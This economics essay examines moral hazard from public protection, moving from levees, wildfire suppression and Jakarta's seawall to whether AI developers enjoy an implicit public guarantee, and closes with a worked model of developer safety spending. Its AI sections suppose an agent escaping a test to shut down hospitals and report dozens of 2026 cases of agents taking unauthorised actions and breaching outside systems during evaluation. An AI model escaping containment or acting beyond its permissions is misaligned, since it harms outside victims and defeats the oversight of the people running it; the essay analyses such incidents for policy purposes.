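This response is large but far less than tenfold. If a town of 1,000 houses would have added 20 a year, a 50 per cent increase means 30 a year. After 30 years it has 1,900 houses instead of 1,600, or 19 per cent more. By the formula above, with r at 10, the extra houses offset about 2 per cent of the levee's benefit. Even in a town that began with almost no houses, building 50 per cent faster can't produce more than 1.5 times as many, which would offset about 6 per cent. To have ten times as many houses after 30 years as it would have had otherwise, the town would need to add 500 a year, 25 times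 its old rate.

If floods behind the levee did three times as much damage to each house, having 50 per cent more houses there would offset about 21 per cent of the levee's benefit, and the levee would still cut the average loss by more than half. The 50 per cent estimate could also overstate the added danger, since some of the new houses might otherwise have been built on an unprotected stretch of the same river.

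The calculation is much less favorable to levees around empty land. If nobody would have lived on the flood plain without the levee, every flood loss there is one that would not otherwise have happened. This is the case in Kydland and Prescott's example, where families built houses only because they expected a levee. A levee can therefore reduce losses around an old town but increase them around a field, even if it holds back the same floods in both places.

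*Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2025) examines houses that sold more than once and finds that levees raised home values by 3 to 4 per cent in the areas they protected. But a levee can push water onto nearby land, and home values there fell by 1 to 5 per cent. If there are as many houses on that land as behind the levee, the losses could cancel most of the gain.

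In slides from an earlier stage of the work, Bradt and Aldy (2023) concluded that the costs of levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers appeared to exceed their benefits. A levee can be a poor investment even if nobody behaves carelessly, because it costs too much or worsens flooding in neighbouring areas. House prices may also miss some of the benefit, because buyers underestimate the risk of rare floods and because some of the savings go to the federal flood insurance programme, which would have paid for part of the damage.

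People may also build in dangerous places for reasons that have little to do with public protection. Lin, McDermott and Michaels (2024) examined construction along the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Houses standing in 1990 still reflected a long habit of avoiding land prone to flooding and sea level rise. Over the next 20 years, builders added about as much housing on such land as on safer land, and in densely built coastal areas they added more on the risky land.

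Lin and colleagues found this hard to explain by moral hazard or ignorance alone, and concluded that people accept the risk to live near a city. Earlier generations may have already used the safe land close to town, leaving newcomers to choose between a low-lying plot nearby and a long commute. If so, some of the growth that follows a levee would have happened without it, and G is smaller than a count of new houses implies.

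### Firefighting as a subsidy to homeowners

A levee costs much the same to build whether it protects 100 houses or 1,000, but firefighters have to respond to each fire, and what they spend depends on who lives nearby. From 1985 to 2017, American wildfires caused $51 billion in property damage, and federal agencies spent $43 billion fighting fires, according to *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2019). Federal and state governments bear much of the cost of firefighting, while homeowners and local officials decide where the houses go.

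Baylis and Boomhower estimated how much firefighting spending was due to homes by comparing large fires that started in the same national forest at different distances from the nearest house, allowing for weather, slope and vegetation. A fire that started within 5 kilometres of a home would have cost about 70 per cent less to fight if there had been no homes within 25 kilometres, and 90 per cent less if there had been none within 40. Lightning fires, whose locations people don't influence, showed the same pattern.

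Two fires in Idaho in the summer of 2000 show how much a nearby town can add to the cost of fighting a fire. The Clear Creek Fire burned 217,000 acres, mostly empty mountains, but it came close enough to the town of Salmon that crews spent $71 million trying to stop it. Farther west, in similar terrain, managers monitored a 182,000-acre fire but let it burn, at a cost of about half a million dollars.

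The cost of fighting a fire depends most on whether there are any homes nearby. Having between 1 and 31 homes within 30 kilometres almost doubled the cost. With 300 homes it was 5 times as high as with none, and with more than 10,000 it was 6.5 times as high. If a fire costs $1 million to fight in empty country, 300 homes add $4 million, or about $13,000 each, while 10,000 homes add $5.5 million, or $550 each. The cost per home is lower in a town because crews digging a firebreak on its edge protect every house behind it.

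The subsidy to each owner therefore varies widely. Baylis and Boomhower estimated how much, in today's value, the government should expect to spend on protecting each of 8.6 million western homes. The figure was under $500 for half of them, over $3,800 for the 5 per cent most expensive to protect and over $12,700 for the top 1 per cent. These figures cover only the direct cost of federal firefighting. Adding the cost of keeping crews ready and of federal payments to local fire services roughly doubled the figures at the top. On that wider measure, protection for 1 per cent of homes was worth more than 19.6 per cent of the property's price, or nearly $59,000 for a $300,000 house.

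Free protection worth $500 probably won't change where an owner builds. The larger subsidy for an isolated plot in a dry forest could easily persuade someone to build there, just as cheap flood insurance can lead a family to pick a riverside plot. Because he doesn't pay for this protection, he also has no reason to prefer a small plot near other houses, where the same fire crews could protect him for much less.

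The government hasn't promised any particular homeowner a fire crew, but Baylis and Boomhower knew of no part of the United States where nobody tries to save homes from a wildfire. Even in the few areas with no fire service, neighbouring services may come to help. Because nearly all homeowners can expect someone to try to save their homes, researchers have no unprotected places to use for comparison.

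The size of the subsidy from wildfire suppression is much better established than its effect on behaviour. Baylis and Boomhower offer only rough calculations of how much extra building it causes, and they couldn't observe whether protected owners cleared less brush or chose cheaper, more flammable roofs. The published version of their paper, *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), dropped "moral hazard" from its title but kept the finding that the subsidy can exceed 20 per cent of a home's value.

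Firefighting seems to protect homes. *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* (2022) compared the final boundaries of more than 1,400 fires with the location of nearby property and found that fires were more likely to stop spreading as they approached homes, especially expensive ones.

But putting out fires can make later fires worse. In a review of wildfire economics, Bayham and colleagues (2022) explain that successful firefighting kept fire out of landscapes that had evolved with it, so dry wood and brush built up. Meanwhile, more valuable property moved into these landscapes. In the break-even rule, r falls as G rises. If firefighting cuts average damage by a factor of ten at first, but only by a factor of four once fuel has built up, then a fivefold growth in property is enough to leave people with larger losses than if nobody had fought the fires.

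### Jakarta and the seawall

Jakarta faces the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Sea Level Rise*, a set of lecture slides by Balboni and Hsiao (2023), about 32 million people live in the city and 35 per cent of it will be below sea level by 2050. The government has proposed a seawall, which would cost up to $40 billion according to the slides.

The economist Allan Hsiao modelled how a seawall affects where people live. Developers put up buildings that last for decades, and the government pays for defence. Because the sea keeps rising, the government has to keep raising the wall. Building on the coast today therefore commits later governments to defending the coast, at a higher cost each time.

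A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. In each generation, living on the coast is worth 6 more than living inland. The wall costs 3 in the first generation and 10 in the second. Moving the city inland in the second generation costs 8 if developers built expecting to stay, but 1 if they expected to leave and put up cheaper buildings.

| Plan | First generation | Second generation | Total |
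|---|---|---|---|
| Build inland from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build on the coast to stay, and keep the wall | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 10 = −4 | −1 |
| Build on the coast to stay, then move | 6 − 3 = 3 | −8 | −5 |
| Build on the coast for one generation, then move | 6 − 3 = 3 | −1 | 2 |

The best plan is to use the coast for a generation and then leave. But if developers expect the government to keep the wall, they build to stay. The second government would lose 4 by defending the coast and 8 by moving everyone, so it defends, as the developers expected. The first government has little reason to prevent this if it counts only its own generation, because the wall then looks like a gain of 3. Balboni and Hsiao point out that a current government can force a future one to act, but the future government can't regulate the current one. The same thing happens between levels of government when coastal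 residents pressure the city and the city pressures the state.

Hsiao's model combines estimates of where people want to live, how developers build, how likely floods are and what a wall would cost. According to the slides, flood risk alone can't explain Jakarta's property prices, but the prices make sense if buyers and developers expect the government to defend the coast. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao 2023) concluded that moral hazard causes "severe lock-in" and limits migration inland even over the long run. Policies that reward moving inland reduce the problem. The summary of Hsiao's 2024 talk, *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation*, describes the wall as delaying the move inland, which sounds somewhat milder.

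The strength of this result depends on the model, because we cannot observe what Jakarta would look like if its government had credibly refused to build a wall. Coastal prices may also be high because jobs are concentrated there, as on the American coasts. Hsiao's model includes demand for each part of the city, which should account for some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

The case also shows why G has to compare the coast with what it would have become without the wall. Suppose the rising sea would have driven four-fifths of the people inland, but everyone stays because of the wall. G is then 5, even though no new houses were built. This matters because moving is one of the most valuable ways to cope with a rising sea. Balboni and Hsiao cite an estimate that sea level rise will reduce world output in 2200 by 0.11 per cent if people can migrate, and by 4.5 per cent if they can't.

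Public investment inland can therefore partly replace a threat to stop defending the coast. In research on Vietnam that the slides summarise, Balboni examined whether the country had put its new roads in the right places, given that the sea may rise by a metre over a century. Road networks planned for a rising sea did better than otherwise comparable ones, with long-run gains and some short-run costs.

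Bishnoi's *The policy standoff between reducing flood damage and avoiding it* describes Hsiao's remedy as a commitment to protect the coast only minimally, or to withdraw protection in stages so that people have time to move. It adds that a government that announced this would be unlikely to win another election.

Indonesia is going ahead with the wall. China Daily's *Jakarta to begin work on seawall in Sept* (February 2026) put the cost of the whole project at up to $80 billion over about 20 years. President Prabowo has asked Jakarta to pay for its own segment, and the city's governor has agreed to help with the financing. Having to find some of the money should make city officials think harder about what they allow on the coast. But unless the city recovers the cost from coastal property, developers will still get the wall's protection for free.

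## Whether AI developers already have an implicit public guarantee

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers of 200 hospitals. The hospitals and their patients sue the developer, its customers leave, and it can't repay the money it borrowed to buy chips. Government engineers spend weeks getting the hospitals running again, and patients who missed treatment need help long before a court decides who was to blame.

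The state might end up paying the developer's lenders, the damages, the engineers or the patients. People could reasonably expect it to pay some of these and not others. The payments also matter to the developer in different ways, since it might count on the state to pay the engineers and still expect to go bankrupt.

### When developers could count on the state

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for charity hazard among developers of the most advanced AI. An AI disaster must be big enough to set off an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to support it afterwards. Trout wants governments to require major developers to insure against catastrophes. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and could gain from such a rule, though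 he states that it did not fund the research.

He considers the size condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, such as a criminal using AI to make a biological weapon or AI agents causing critical infrastructure to fail. He thinks the importance condition is increasingly likely to hold, because American administrations of both parties have treated the industry as critical.

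Events since then support him. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the United States to give AI the label it already gives to sectors such as banking and energy. The label would give an industry exposed to cyberattacks access to federal services and tools. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

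Neither step is a promise to pay an AI company's debts. Banking has been labeled "critical" for years, and the authorities still let hundreds of small banks fail after 2008.

Trout's conditions also fit some of the hospital bills better than others. The government would rescue a developer only if it valued the AI industry, but it would repair the hospitals even if it thought AI worthless. It would pay for emergency work and help victims after any big enough disaster.

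Trout adds that a disaster could provoke a regulatory backlash, and that the more likely this is, the less likely a bailout becomes. But a government can bail out companies and also regulate them more strictly. American officials rescued the banks in 2008, and Congress passed much stricter banking rules two years later. A developer's owners could fear new rules and still expect the company to survive.

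### The developer's lenders and owners

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could help finance the company's chips by making borrowing cheaper and allowing more debt for each dollar of the owners' money. A guarantee does the same for a bank. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her use of that word had muddied the point.

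The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers, and that others would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. He added that it had discussed loan guarantees, but for building chip factories in the United States.

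Sacks's promise has the same weakness as any other promise not to rescue. His argument about competitors is stronger, because it explains why a future official might want to refuse. If one developer failed and its customers could switch to four others within a week, the government would have little reason to rescue it.

This argument fails if the developers get into trouble together. They buy similar chips and depend on many of the same investors, so a slump in AI spending could hurt them all. In 1979 a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station damaged public trust in every American nuclear plant, including the well-run ones, and Trout thinks a bad enough AI accident would do the same to AI. A single careless developer could then cause a crisis for the whole industry, and Farhi and Tirole's model of banks suggests that a rescue is most likely in a general crisis.

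A government can also keep a service going without saving the owners. The utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 under billions of dollars in wildfire claims, but it kept supplying power to millions of Californians. An AI start-up would be harder to keep running through a bankruptcy. Most of its assets are algorithms, reputation and staff, as Trout points out, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the best engineers left in the first month, there might be little left to take over. Officials who wanted to save the company would therefore feel pressure to act before it went bankrupt, while the owners still held their stakes.

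### What lenders seem to believe

Lenders who expected a rescue would charge AI companies less than the risk of default justifies, as they did with large banks. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised much of their early money by selling shares. Companies that build data centres for them have done a lot of the borrowing, including Oracle, which has taken on heavy debt partly to supply OpenAI. In late 2025 the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default with a credit default swap rose to about 1.25 per cent of the sum insured, its highest level since 2009.

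Creditors of the largest American banks put the chance of a rescue at about 87 per cent. If Oracle's lenders had been as confident, they would have expected to bear only 13 per cent of any loss, and the premium for bearing the full risk would have been about 9.6 per cent a year. Assuming that lenders lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, that premium implies a 16 per cent chance of default each year, which is implausibly high for a company with an investment-grade credit rating. Oracle's lenders must therefore have thought a rescue much less likely than the banks' creditors did.

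This evidence is a year old, and Oracle doesn't develop the most advanced models itself, so a government might rescue OpenAI and leave Oracle's lenders to take a loss. Anthropic recently went public in what CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls a massive IPO, and a more direct test may soon be possible. Economists can compare Anthropic's share price with the cost of insuring its debt, as the IMF did for banks, if enough investors trade that insurance for its price to be reliable.

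### Whether guaranteed loans would make a developer careless

Friar was talking about loans for chips, so the guarantee would have covered the risk that OpenAI had built too much. A guarantee of the loans could also raise or lower the separate risk that OpenAI's models would hurt someone.

Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can go bankrupt because it caused an accident or because it ran out of money. A company that mainly fears accident claims may take more care than is worth the cost, because an accident would also cost it all its future profits. A company that mainly fears running out of money takes too little care, since every dollar it spends on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Evans and Gilpatric built the model for accidents like pollution, where being careful doesn't attract customers.

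OpenAI may have been closer to the company that fears running out of money. According to one report, it lost $5 billion in 2024, and its projections at the time implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. In this model, guaranteed loans would ease the financial pressure and could make OpenAI more careful. They would also let it build faster, in an industry that Trout already considers a race for market share. If building faster leads OpenAI to release more powerful systems with less testing, the guarantee does harm even if the company spends more on safety.

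### Damages that a court might order

To see which developers might be judgment-proof, Trout asked whether each could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion. He chose this figure because it's about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, as each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups, including Mistral and Cohere, probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they would need investors willing to put in more money right after a disaster. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay than its revenue suggested, since it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and controlled a huge supercomputer. He based these judgments on finances from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic's public listing has probably made it easier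 for it to raise money.

The finding surprised Trout, who had earlier described judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. His job is unlikely to explain the finding, because it weakens one of the usual arguments for the compulsory insurance he recommends. But $20 billion isn't much for a catastrophe. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion, and an engineered pandemic could cost trillions. Trout's test shows that the largest companies could pay for a serious accident, but it doesn't show that they could pay for the disasters that most worry people.

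Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution prevents $25 million of harm on average, so it's worth the money. Whether the developer takes it depends on how much the disaster would cost the company:

| Developer | Its loss in the disaster | Its expected saving | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
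| Can pay all the damages | $5 billion | $25 million | Yes |
| Has $1 billion and no future profits to lose | $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| Has $1 billion, and bankruptcy would also cost it $4 billion of future profits | $5 billion | $25 million | Yes |
| Has a legal shield and would keep its customers | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The developer with $4 billion of future profits is as careful as the one that could pay everything, even though its victims would get only a fifth of what they lost. This is one reason judgment-proofness may matter less than it seems for companies that investors expect to become very profitable. A rescue that kept the owners in place would greatly weaken their incentive to be careful. If they knew they would keep their future profits after a disaster, their expected saving from the precaution would fall from $25 million to $5 million, and they would skip it.

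Trout thinks other pressures matter at least as much. He asks whether Altman and Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't. This is an intuition about two people, but it fits his view that the race for market share and founders' excessive optimism about rare disasters would make developers careless even if they could pay for the damage.

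The table also assumes that courts would order the damages. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who is responsible when an AI agent does harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The company that deploys a model also shapes its behaviour, so the developer can blame its customer. If a developer expects only a one-in-five chance of losing in court, its expected saving in the example drops to $5 million, however rich it is.

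### Laws that would shield developers

Some proposals would give developers explicit legal protection. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect the most advanced developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the protection extends to cases where AI helps someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, which the bill has no means of enforcing, and would lose the protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

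Read literally, this means a developer that carelessly caused $900 million of property damage might have to pay for all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion might pay nothing. The shield would apply only to catastrophes, where the fear of losing customers or reputation is also least likely to restrain a company, because it might not survive anyway. The shield wouldn't protect a developer that ignored an obvious danger, but it would remove the legal reason to take precautions that a sensible company would take but that it wouldn't be reckless to skip.

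OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and an incident reporting system. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that the law typically ignores the injurer's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, so the bill set a very low bar. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible". Experts told the magazine in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass.

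A shield like this costs the state nothing at first, because the victims bear the loss. It therefore isn't strictly a public guarantee, although it affects how careful the developer is in the same way. It becomes one if the government later compensates the victims, since taxpayers would then pay for losses that the law had excused the developer from covering.

The White House published its own AI framework in March 2026. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, describes the framework and an accompanying cyber strategy as leaving governance mainly to the private sector, with industry-led standards in place of detailed federal rules. Companies remained uncertain about what legal protection they would have in cybersecurity. That approach could give a developer some comfort, but it is hardly a guarantee.

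### Emergency work and help for victims

In an interview published the same week as Friar's remarks, Altman had also said that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he had meant disasters such as a huge cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which only a government could deal with. He didn't think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

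This comes close to describing an implicit guarantee. Altman expects the state to handle the damage but doesn't want a formal contract, which would normally come with a premium. He may well be right that only the state could handle it. No private company could run a vaccination campaign for a whole country, and a government that could stop an epidemic would not wait to find out whose model had helped to start it.

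A government that pays for an emergency response can still recover the money from the responsible company afterwards. Trout briefly examined Deepwater Horizon and found little sign that the government had let the responsible companies off. They had relied on its emergency services and money during the spill, but that matters much less if they later repaid it. A developer that expects to pay for the clean-up has nearly as much reason to prevent the accident as one that must do the clean-up itself. Trout also notes that in nuclear power, private insurers are part of the government's emergency plan and stand ready to send money and staff.

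Some public containment for AI already exists. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a Treasury-managed clearinghouse that the White House created for software flaws discovered by advanced AI models. If the clearinghouse helps software companies fix a flaw before an agent exploits it, the agent's developer avoids a lawsuit without doing anything. But the developer gains little by being careless, because Gold Eagle can help fix only the flaws that someone reports.

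The security firms Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll have turned away some victims of cyberattacks because AI-enabled attacks have created so much demand, according to reports cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. A hospital that can't hire a private response team will ask the government for one. Officials may then provide a service they never promised, and attacked organisations may come to expect it next time.

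Help for victims affects developers only indirectly. If the state gives a patient $50,000 and she can still sue for her full loss, the developer owes the same amount. Relief weakens the incentive to take care when it replaces lawsuits, and Congress has made that substitution before. Ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law limited their liability for the attacks to about what their insurance covered, and it created a public fund for victims who agreed not to sue them.

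No law had promised the airlines any of this. They were also victims, since terrorists had hijacked their planes. A developer whose own agent attacked a hospital would get less sympathy, but one whose model helped terrorists make a weapon would look more like an airline. If AI developers have an implicit guarantee against liability, it's probably stronger for misuse by others than for accidents with their own systems.

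### How officials treated developers after the incidents of 2026

Developers have already had accidents with their own systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. The executive's own count is over 80. In about half of the cases, the agents reached outside the company, for example to the AI platform Hugging Face or the website of Australia's public health insurance.

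Victims outside the companies sometimes learned of breaches late. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after its breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. Until they knew, the victims couldn't ask for compensation or protect themselves. They bore the early losses without any public guarantee, as people downstream of a polluting factory do. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in making companies feel exposed, but CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also says that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

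On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. The warning followed a breach by Anthropic, according to Eastland. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sacks, who had by then left the White House, both argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, drawing on Bloomberg, reported in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that the Federal Trade Commission also took steps towards legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products.

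None of these officials offered to pay for the harm, which is evidence against a general guarantee. But threats that don't specify penalties deter only developers who expect someone to carry them out. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use. The Justice Department's task force focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and its duties include advising on proposals that promote AI innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell.

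The government's practical guidance is voluntary too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, asks developers to shut down misbehaving agents, keep the evidence, notify the government and affected parties, and strengthen containment before resuming. A developer that followed this advice would bear the cost of the interruption, and the delay could lose it market share. Ignoring the advice would break no rule, though it might count against the developer in court.

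### Who would get relief under the November advice

The Super Intelligence Force seemed to change its tone after a meeting on 12 November, when it advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyberattacks. Reporters disagreed about which companies it meant.

An unnamed official told Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News, that the advice was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Agencies would limit the companies' legal liability for 12 months, perhaps longer. If so, the task force offered developers partial protection from liability a month after threatening them.

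Other accounts describe relief for the companies that suffer the attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, on the grounds that their protections had been reasonable until recently. Newsroom America mentions at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and stronger protection for operators of critical infrastructure. CNA, relying on a statement about the meeting, reports that officials discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and, separately, ways for infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

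The second reading is more likely. Three accounts support it, one of them quoting the task force, and the argument about outdated defences applies to a hacked bank or water company but hardly to a developer whose agent did the hacking. The official who spoke to Bloomberg may have confused the two topics. The accounts overlap in one respect, because an AI developer that is itself the victim of a cyberattack could qualify for the relief like any other victim.

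On this reading, the advice does little to shield developers from the consequences of harm their systems cause. It concerns penalties from regulators, so a hospital could still sue the company whose agent attacked it. Any moral hazard would arise mainly among the hospitals, banks and utilities that the relief covers, which would have less to fear from regulators if they put off improving their defences. The requirement to report in good faith limits this, and the reports could help the government protect others. The relief is also supposed to be temporary, but it could be extended, as Congress has repeatedly done with the flood insurance programme.

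## A worked model of how public resilience could weaken a developer's precautions

A developer that expects public defences to catch its mistakes has less to lose from making them. How much less careful it becomes depends on what it stood to lose and on what kind of defence the state builds. The small model below illustrates why. It doesn't come from a published paper, and all its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

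### A developer that can lose less than it destroys

Suppose a developer is about to release a powerful AI system. It can buy safety effort, such as testing and monitoring, in units that cost c = $1 billion each. If it buys s units, the chance that the system ever causes a serious accident is p(s). An accident would do L = $500 billion of damage, but the developer can lose at most A = $100 billion, because that is all it has. It wants to keep the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss as low as possible:

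c × s + p(s) × A.

Start with p(s) = e^(−s). Each unit of effort then removes about 63 per cent of whatever risk remains, so the chance of an accident is 37 per cent after one unit, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. With this curve, when the chance is p, a little more effort saves the developer p × A for each unit. At 5 per cent it is saving money at a rate of $5 billion for every $1 billion it spends, so it keeps buying. It stops when the saving has fallen to the cost, p × A = c, which means

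p = c / A = 1 per cent.

Reducing the probability of harm to 1 per cent takes 4.6 units of precaution, which costs $4.6 billion. The expected harm is then 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, of which the developer expects to bear only $1 billion.

If the developer could lose the full $500 billion, it would keep buying precautions until the chance of an accident was 0.2 per cent. That would cost another $1.6 billion and reduce the expected harm by $4 billion. The developer stops early because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay for all the harm. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the standard account, that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might likewise spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, or build a plant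 that it shouldn't build.

Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Shavell proved that under this rule, people with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care increases with assets. In this model, likewise, a developer with $1 billion or less spends nothing on safety, and above that, each doubling of its assets halves the chance of an accident.

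### Defences that stop accidents

Now suppose the state builds defences that stop an accident with probability r before it does any damage, for example by cutting off a runaway agent before it reaches a hospital's computers. (For levees, r meant the factor by which they cut the average loss. Here it is a probability.) The developer pays only when the defences fail, so an accident costs it (1 − r)A on average instead of A. It therefore stops buying safety effort sooner, at

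p = c / ((1 − r)A).

If the defences stop half of all accidents, an accident costs the developer $50 billion on average, and the developer lets the chance of an accident rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Half of accidents still become disasters, so the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent and the expected harm stays at $5 billion. The developer's weaker precautions have offset 100 per cent of the defences' benefit.

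This would happen with other numbers too. The expected harm is the chance of an accident, times the share that gets through, times the damage:

[c / ((1 − r)A)] × (1 − r) × L = cL / A.

The (1 − r) cancels, so the strength of the defences doesn't affect the harm until they stop more than 99 per cent of accidents. At 99 per cent, an accident costs the developer only $1 billion on average, so the developer no longer buys any safety effort. It has no precautions left to cut, so any further improvement in the defences reduces the harm.

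Below that point, the developer gets the whole benefit. When the defences stop half of all accidents, its safety spending falls from $4.6 billion to $3.9 billion, while its expected loss remains $1 billion. In effect, taxpayers have paid to cut the developer's safety budget by $0.7 billion, and nobody outside the company is any safer. Society as a whole still comes out slightly ahead if the defences cost less than the $0.7 billion the developer saves.

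A bailout would be worse. If the state paid half of the developer's losses instead of stopping half of its accidents from doing damage, the developer would still let the chance of an accident rise to 2 per cent. But every accident would do damage, so the expected harm would double to $10 billion.

### When safety spending has diminishing returns

The offset is smaller if each extra unit of safety effort removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the one before. Suppose p(s) = 1/(1 + s). The first unit halves the risk, but the tenth lowers it only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. Now a little more effort saves the developer p² times what an accident costs it, so it stops when

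p = √(c / ((1 − r)A)).

Without public defences, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent and the expected harm is $50 billion. If defences stop half of all accidents, the developer spends less on precautions, and the chance of an accident before the defences act rises to 14.1 per cent. Expected harm falls to $35.4 billion, but it would have fallen to $25 billion if the developer had kept up its spending. The cut in spending therefore offsets 41 per cent of the defences' benefit.

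In this example the developer cuts its safety budget by $2.9 billion, about four times the cut under the first curve, but the chance of an accident rises by less than half instead of doubling. A big cut in safety spending therefore doesn't have to cause a big offset, because the size of the offset depends on what share of the risk the money was removing.

The offset can also exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that $10 billion would remove the risk entirely and p(s) = (1 − s/10)². The developer spends $9.5 billion without defences and $9 billion with them. Cutting that last half-billion quadruples the chance of an accident, from 0.25 to 1 per cent, and the expected harm doubles from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Nobody knows which curve is closest to the truth for AI, and different kinds of accident may have different curves.

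### Defences that shrink the damage

Some defences reduce the damage from accidents rather than preventing them. Backup generators keep patients alive after an attack on the power grid, and a stock of vaccines limits an epidemic that has already begun. Let r now be the share of the damage that such measures prevent, so that the residual loss is (1 − r)L. The developer pays for the residual loss, up to everything it has.

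On the first curve, p = e^(−s), the developer takes as much care as before if the state halves the damage. An accident would still do $250 billion of harm, far more than the developer could pay, so it would still lose $100 billion. The chance of an accident stays at 1 per cent, so the expected harm also halves, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If the state prevents 80 per cent of the damage, the expected harm falls to $1 billion.

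At this point the residual loss is $100 billion, the most the developer can pay. Any further reduction in the damage also reduces what the developer would have to pay, so it takes less care. If the state prevents 90 per cent of the damage, an accident costs $50 billion, but the chance of one rises to 2 per cent, so the expected harm is still $1 billion. It stays at that level as the defences improve, until they prevent so much damage that the developer spends nothing on safety.

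Without defences, a developer rich enough to pay for all the damage would cause the same $1 billion of expected harm. Shrinking the damage to what the developer can afford thus removes the effect of its being judgment-proof.

These defences also reduce damage that the developer would never spend its own money to reduce. If it paid to cut the damage from $500 billion to $250 billion, it would still lose $100 billion in an accident, so it would gain nothing. In this model, public spending on generators therefore doesn't replace any private spending. *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) reports a related finding, that the effects of being judgment-proof depend on whether an injurer's own precautions can reduce the probability of an accident, the size of the harm or both.

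This conclusion would not hold for a developer that worked to a fixed safety target. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, and the paper describes how a developer could argue that its models are safe on net even if people misuse them, because society has become more robust. The developer would calculate how far public measures reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the harm if it does. Suppose a developer promised to keep expected harm below $5 billion and counted public defences towards that limit. Whenever the state halved the damage from an accident, the developer could let the chance of one double and still keep its promise. The offset would then be 100 per cent for generators too.

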